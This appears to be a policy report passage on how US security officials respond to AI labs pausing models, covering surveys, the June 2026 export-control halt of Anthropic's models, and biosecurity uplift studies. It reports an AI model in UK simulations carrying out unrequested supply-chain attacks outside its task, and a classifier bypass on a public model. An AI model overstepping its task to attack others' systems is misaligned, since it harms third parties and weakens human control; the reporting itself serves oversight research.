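None of the 58 published findings concerns a pause in training, internal use or release. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not reprint the full questionnaire, so they may have asked about a pause and left out the results, though nothing they published suggests this. The survey therefore cannot show whether respondents would support a lab that paused, want the Pentagon to drop it, or favour its rivals. Because IST asked about AI in general, the survey also cannot show whether the specific finding that led a lab to pause would change their minds.

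Some answers suggest that a pause would meet resistance. When respondents ranked their worries about AI in the military, they put an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority third. In written answers, many complained that the government adopts AI too slowly, and some blamed its aversion to risk. They were talking mainly about getting existing tools into use, which would be delayed by a pause in release but not by a pause in training. An official could consistently want soldiers to get today's models sooner and labs to build the next ones more slowly.

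Respondents also distrusted the labs. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the survey, stressed that the government cannot verify what frontier labs claim. Respondents wrote that officials depend on the industry's expertise and cannot tell hype from technical fact, and one said that companies keep promising everything while their models "fail drastically" in national-security work. If a lab paused and cited a test that only its own staff had run, people with these views might see the announcement as marketing or as a way to shape regulation in the lab's favour. Shanahan and Reiner argued for building independent testing inside and outside government. That would help a lab with a genuine finding, since officials could check it.

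### Sample, funding and former officials

If the 111 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and about thirteen for the 56 people in the Compton comparison. The three-point lean towards safety is smaller than either margin. The sample was not random, so the true uncertainty is larger and harder to measure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably attracted people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Two-thirds of those invited did not finish, and those who spent up to fifty minutes on a survey about AI risk may well have been more worried than those who did not. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

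FLI's funding is a reason to read the results with care. FLI published the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and it had organised the March 2023 letter that Sherman dismissed. A funder with those aims could influence which questions IST asked and which results it put in the headline. The funding is less likely to have changed the answers, which were confidential. IST wrote the questions with input from the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation that studies predictions, and two of that institute's staff co-wrote the report. IST also published results that do not help FLI's case, such as the low estimates of extinction risk. At the launch, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's national-security work, asked policymakers for better cyber tools for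 poorly funded defenders, talks with China, and use of the government's existing powers, but not for a pause.

The 87% of respondents with government experience includes both current and former officials, and the published results do not separate them. Co-author Bridget Williams said at the launch that many respondents were still in government. Former officials know how agencies think, but they no longer award contracts or answer to a president who has made winning the AI race his policy. Senior officials in 2026 have mostly rejected a slowdown in public, but serving officials might say things in a confidential survey that they would not say publicly. The survey is therefore better evidence of what security professionals privately worry about than of what their departments will do. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verma and Karlen, 2026)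 reports that by late October IST had also brought together people from industry, government and research to examine the results.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026, overlapping with the other survey by many weeks. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the survey, so FLI's interests do not explain its results. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, mostly from CFR's own members. These respondents were less closely connected to the security agencies than IST's respondents were. Only 28% of those who gave their field named international relations or security studies, 12% worked in national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

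CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, contains no question about a pause, the probability of a catastrophe or the acceptable level of risk. CFR did ask respondents how a serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions would change their forecasts for 2035. More than 70% thought it would make AI rules more coherent across countries, and only 9% expected it to have little effect. That agrees with Greg Allen's remark about the Gladstone plan, that only a shock would bring strict limits. But Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* presents the result as showing that an accident was the "most likely trigger for change". CFR did not ask which trigger was most likely. Respondents rated each event separately, and a binding treaty also scored above 70%.

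More than 60% of CFR's respondents also expected an accident to leave fewer actors able to build frontier models. A government could cause this by licensing a few trusted labs and letting them continue, so an accident might lead to strict control without a pause. The largest group of respondents named the United States and China, acting together, as the likely drivers of any binding international agreement. A pause agreed by both countries would avoid the main objection to one lab stopping alone, but more than 80% of respondents expected the world's AI rules to remain fragmented in 2035.

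## Have cyber findings led a government to halt a model?

In June 2026 a cyber finding led the United States government to halt the release of two models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after officials learned that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and the department kept its controls on Fable 5 for 18 days. Officials wanted the halt and Anthropic objected, which is the reverse of the backlash thesis, where a lab wants to stop and officials object.

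### A model withheld in April

Two months earlier, in April, Anthropic had voluntarily limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies and institutions, warning that the model's ability to find security flaws in software made wider distribution too risky, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The group got access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cyber defence programme. By early June the programme included about 200 firms, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

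When the model was withheld in April, officials who think withholding any model helps China could have objected. They focused instead on its cyber abilities, Biswas reports, and in June the administration asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cyber testing before release. The Pentagon did list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but that was in March, over the company's limits on military use. April was a mild test of the backlash thesis, though. The biggest American technology firms had the model and China did not, so officials worried about the race had little to complain about.

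The testing request became the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. The order limited early access to 30 days, down from 90 in a May draft, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Anthropic released its next models one week into those 60 days.

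### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was offered to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous cyber requests and block them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they had approved it, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

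Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, alerted the government, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross discussed the matter by phone with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source familiar with the calls told FOX Business that Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details and had simply asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it had never refused to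 fix anything. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. If those reports are right, officials first sought a voluntary pause in release and ordered one when they did not get it.

Anthropic received the order on 12 June. It required a licence for any transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the copy that Reuters saw. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the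 first export control on specific AI models.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said that Lutnick had not explained his concern in any detail. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier.

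### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest it tried, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese lab.

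The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability a system gives someone beyond the tools they already have. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, Chinese military intelligence loses nothing without Fable 5, at least for this one technique. Officials could fairly answer that a bypass that unlocks little today may unlock more next month. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

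Anthropic later proposed a common way to score jailbreaks so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms. Its draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could obtain it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria if Anthropic's account is right, and high if the officials' account is.

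The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic published a detailed case, while officials gave only an outline of theirs, anonymously. Anthropic reported that researchers at the government's AI testing centre, which is part of Lutnick's own department, had examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and found both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described the centre's view accurately, Lutnick either had other information or gave more weight to what officials saw as the company's attitude. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same ability.

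### Export law as a brake

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to block a model, and Lutnick found one in export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
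- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The bureau may do so when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the item.

Such a notice is called an "is informed" letter. Because it is confidential and addressed to one company, an official can act quickly without issuing a public rule, but other developers have to guess what the standard is.

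Lawyers doubted that export law reaches this far. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but never the model's weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this resembles cloud computing, which the bureau had treated as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support this view. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau had none.

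The Commerce Department's best reply is probably distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. If a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt a program in its runnable form, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it.

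Lutnick also applied the military-intelligence rule, which covers particular countries, to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Export law would be even harder to use against a training run. A company that trains a model on American servers sends nothing abroad, although the government might bar its foreign staff from the work. The bureau has not since built a general power to halt models. In November 2026 it extended its rules to foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule removed a Biden-era control on model weights, which the administration had already declined to enforce. Another halt under export law would probably require another letter to a single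 company.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove reports. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

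| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for Americans the government had chosen, and the model with more safeguards, which foreigners could also use, came back last. This order makes much more sense if officials were worried mainly about who had access than if they thought the underlying model was too dangerous for anyone to run.

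In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon-reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own figures, but the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work.

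Officials described the outcome as a success for American leadership. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, praised government and industry for working together in a new way. A department spokesman told Bloomberg that the aim had been to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". None of them expressed regret about the halt or argued that labs should stop more often.

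### What the halt left running

The June order ranks highest on the scale of official welcome because the government compelled the stop. That is strong evidence against the claim that security officials will always put speed first. But officials halted only the release. Anthropic could keep training, and its American staff could keep using the models, but its foreign staff could not.

The order also fits the logic of the AI race. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from Chinese military intelligence both reduces a danger to the country and protects an American lead, so an official could support it whether he was more concerned about the threat or about losing the advantage. But a lab that stops training because its model has begun to deceive its operators gives up some of that lead, and officials have to decide whether the danger justifies the loss.

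Officials did accept some loss. American companies and agencies went without both models for two weeks, though Lutnick could have exempted them on the first day. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Mythos 5 was a tool for finding security flaws before attackers do, and Axios reported that losing it had also weakened allies' cyber defences. Lutnick still kept the order in place, which suggests that a specific and recent cyber finding can outweigh the wish to have the best model, at least for two weeks.

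The government soon wanted the model again. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, in keeping with the "without delay" policy in NSPM-11. An agency that tests a model for danger before its release can also learn how the model could be useful to it. Some outlets attributed the reversal partly to fear that foreign rivals would catch up while a leading American model was unavailable, though The Next Web notes that this was their analysis, not an official explanation. Officials would have found a six-month halt much harder to accept.

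The June case also gives little evidence of how officials would treat a lab that pauses by itself. If anything, they seem to have been angry that Anthropic did not do so. Administration officials told FOX Business that the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously with their concerns. A lab that withdraws a model because its cyber safeguards have failed, and tells the government why, would be doing roughly what those officials had asked for.

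### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The government soon put pressure on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, as well. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners approved by officials, at the administration's request. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 that week could not get OpenAI's newest model either, so officials were not steering business to a rival.

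OpenAI later restricted a model because of its own findings. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before. It limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

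OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after confirming the rating, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Like Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI gave most people a guarded model and a few vetted users fuller access. The partial pause in internal use was a larger step because it slowed the company's own work as well as its sales. Both companies could act on a cyber finding and still have a product to offer, including to the government, which makes restricted release much easier for security officials to accept than a stop to training.

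### The British simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, using full simulations that put no real system at risk. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

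The rate for Astra was more than four times as high. The test ran with the classifiers off, so it measured what the model tends to do without that protection, for example after it is stolen. It does not give the rate for the version that customers use, and the model may behave differently in a simulation than on a live network.

The model attacked without being told to, so vetting its users would not remove the danger. A trustworthy operator could set a permitted task and the model could still attack someone else's systems. The test is therefore evidence of both a cyber threat and a weakness in human control. Restricting release deals mainly with the cyber threat, so an official who sees this as a hacking problem could be content with better classifiers and a short list of approved users.

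### Does June 2026 meet the forecast?

Shortly before the order, from 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when a major government would restrict an AI release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release, citing safety. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

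Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They thought the first legal trigger might be the EU AI Act's enforcement powers, which were to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. They also thought governments usually regulate how people use a product after it comes out.

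Two days after the survey closed, Lutnick sent his order, the most forceful government action yet against a frontier model. The institute ruled that the order did not resolve the forecast, because the question was about a model's initial release and Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier.

GPT-5.6 comes closer on timing, since the government stepped in before the model was generally available. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* called this a government decision to restrict access. But OpenAI described it as a request, and the institute's criterion requires a directive. The request was apparently non-binding, while the binding order Anthropic received came after release. The institute said it would watch whether later action on GPT-5.6 and related models met its criterion. If it had asked the same people a month later, many would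 probably have named an earlier date.

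## Would a biological-weapons finding be received differently?

The June order concerned a hacking tool, which American agencies wanted to use and keep from China. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so a lab that pauses after finding that its model could help people make them does not deprive the Pentagon of a weapon it wants. The pause may still reduce the country's lead in AI, since the same model also writes code and analyses intelligence. The best-known halts of 2026 followed cyber findings, so the evidence on biology comes mostly from uplift studies, official statements and older decisions to stop dangerous research.

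### Why biology might justify a pause

A contagious pathogen can cross borders and infect the country that released it. Chinese officials therefore have much the same reason as American officials to keep novices from learning how to make one, which weakens the objection that a pause only helps Beijing. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* uses this argument to support a narrower measure, checking orders for synthetic DNA, which neither country has a strong reason to oppose.

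Governments also gain little when knowledge of these weapons spreads. A state can hire specialists to build one, and other states can threaten to retaliate if it uses one. Wide access mostly helps small groups that lack specialists and are hard to deter. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that AI could give ordinary but murderous people the skill they now lack, and that one of them would eventually use it to kill on a huge scale. Several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, despite having money and trained scientists. Specialists fear that a similar group with a capable model would get further.

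This is the danger that the Gladstone report called weaponization, and preventing it is already part of the security agencies' job.

### Would safeguards be enough?

One lab's pause does little if other models offer the same help. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped five cases of possible biological misuse, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic linked the proposal to a military research institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that forwarded refused requests to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator came back under new identities.

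Some developers now test whether a new model offers more dangerous help than models already available. Reflection, an American AI company, ran a small trial testing whether its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an openly published Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this as evidence about the marginal risk of releasing Beam. The same comparison would help an official judge a pause, since a model much more helpful than anything already available gives a lab a far better reason to stop than a high test score alone.

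Refusals may also reduce the danger enough that a pause isn't needed. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher away from the company's more capable models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift. But refusals offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights, and they can obstruct legitimate science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine.

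Governments can also intervene later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical pathogen. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers and AI executives warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode", as Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, quoted it to the White House. They asked Congress to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that obliges recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that do so. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027 and do not cover privately funded buyers, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

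Screening is a less disruptive option for officials than stopping a model, but the delay before screening rules take effect is an argument for a pause. A lab that found a dangerous biological ability in its model in late 2026 could say that holding the model back for a few months would give the government time to bring the rules in sooner and extend them to private buyers. A security official could defend a limited delay with a specific purpose more easily than an open-ended halt.

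### What the uplift studies found

The best laboratory evidence comes from a randomized trial that ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

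| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, but that difference was significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small hindrance to a sizeable benefit.

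The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

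Participants had easier work than a real attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might learn to use it better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A later analysis of the transcripts by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave wrong advice. If bad advice was part of the problem, better models could improve novices' results even if the novices still lack practical skill.

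AI helps much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better than novices with AI. On a difficult test of practical virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

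Earlier studies found little uplift even in written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews an OpenAI evaluation of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

No published randomized trial appears to show whether the models of 2026 help novices do such work in a laboratory. Reflection's trial tested only planning, though the company said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials of more capable models. Nor has anyone publicly tested whether a novice with a 2026 model could complete the whole process, from obtaining materials to producing a working pathogen. Officials would therefore have to judge a biology finding without the most relevant evidence. Those worried about the danger can point to the models'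 rapid progress on written tests, and those who doubt it can point to the 2025 trial.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons and models that can help with novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. The second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons and has been harder to define. Anthropic once described it as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the revised wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks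 more demanding, since a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace such specialists.

In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that they had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic later put Claude Opus 5 in the same category. According to its *Transparency Hub*, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. In each case the company responded to dangerous knowledge by adding safeguards or restricting access, and continued to release models.

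These are a company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model, pointed out how much Anthropic's case depended on labour-intensive evaluations by people. Letting government scientists examine such evaluations first would help a lab persuade officials to accept a biology finding as grounds for a pause.

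Anthropic published its warning about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors on 9 June, and Lutnick's order came three days later. In public accounts of the order, officials discussed cyber abilities and foreign military intelligence but not biology, though they may have had biological concerns that they kept private. The government publicly demanded a halt in response to a reported way around cyber safeguards, but not in response to a frank warning about weapons.

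### What American officials say about AI and biology

U.S. intelligence agencies treat biological weapons as a serious danger, but they have not publicly made AI central to it. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warned that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genome editing could lead to novel biological threats, but did not mention AI in that passage. Elsewhere the agencies wrote that AI could aid weapons design, without specifying biological weapons. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also discussed the two subjects separately in her testimony, which ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) reproduces. The 2024 assessment had raised the possibility that AI could help develop new chemical weapons, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as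 a top global threat in new report* (2026). The 2025 edition drew attention mainly for its statements on deepfakes, Russia's use of AI in war and China's ambition to lead the field.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 linked AI to the danger of malicious actors making pathogens. Its main remedies were screening DNA orders and testing frontier models for security risks. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the plan describes screening as a critical safeguard. The plan did not propose pausing development of models with dangerous biological knowledge.

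Officials also see biotechnology as a race. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned in April 2025 that China was moving towards dominance in the field and asked for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to the technologies in which it restricts American investment abroad, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), it called for more spending on AI for disease surveillance and treatments, along with better model evaluations and safeguards. Officials who share this view could see a pause as a delay in building defences.

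Yet the same administration has stopped biological research that it considers too dangerous. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. He ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China, and suspended it elsewhere until his science office wrote a new policy. The order gave the office 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the policy came only in July 2026. In announcing it, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) affirmed the importance of American leadership in biotechnology but insisted that research be responsible (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Officials who wanted the country to lead in a technology were willing to stop part of the work.

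They did not extend this approach to AI. The new policy sets up a group to monitor AI in the life sciences but does not ban its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that developing computational models that could design novel agents is still allowed unless an entity of concern is involved. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 selects models by their cyber ability, so it could exclude a model that is dangerous in biology.

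### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. His reasons were largely about security. Biological weapons, he said, had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Their effects depended on weather and took days to appear, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. Some advisers also feared that an American programme would show poorer countries, which could not match the US nuclear deterrent, how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

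Several conditions made Nixon's decision easier. The government owned the programme and could close it without negotiating with private companies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some capability, but an interagency review gave Nixon a military case for stopping. Public anger over chemical weapons had grown after an Army nerve-agent test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. Defensive research continued, so the country kept its ability to make vaccines and detect attacks.

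The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. An accidental release of anthrax from a military facility at Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people in 1979, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the Soviet programme. Today, American intelligence agencies think that adversaries keep such programmes partly because they believe the United States has one. Rivals may therefore doubt that a unilateral stop is genuine.

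Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons bears on the backlash thesis because it shows that a president can justify a unilateral stop on security grounds while a powerful rival continues. But Nixon gave up a weapon of little military use and kept a stronger one. Frontier models have many military and civilian uses, and a government that stops developing them has no obvious substitute. The closer parallel would be to remove a model's ability to help with weapons and continue the rest of the work, much as Nixon kept defensive research. His decision was also permanent, while a pause is temporary and requires some idea of when work can resume.

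### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox on a federal research campus. Officials reasoned that an accident with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic, and that they should weigh the benefits of the research against that risk before funding more.

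In January 2012, after two teams made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on similar work. It lasted about a year, during which governments discussed safety rules and American officials drafted a new review process for funding. This is a rare case of researchers pausing for safety and officials using the time, which is the second degree on the scale of official welcome. However, few people in Washington thought the country's military position depended on bird-flu experiments.

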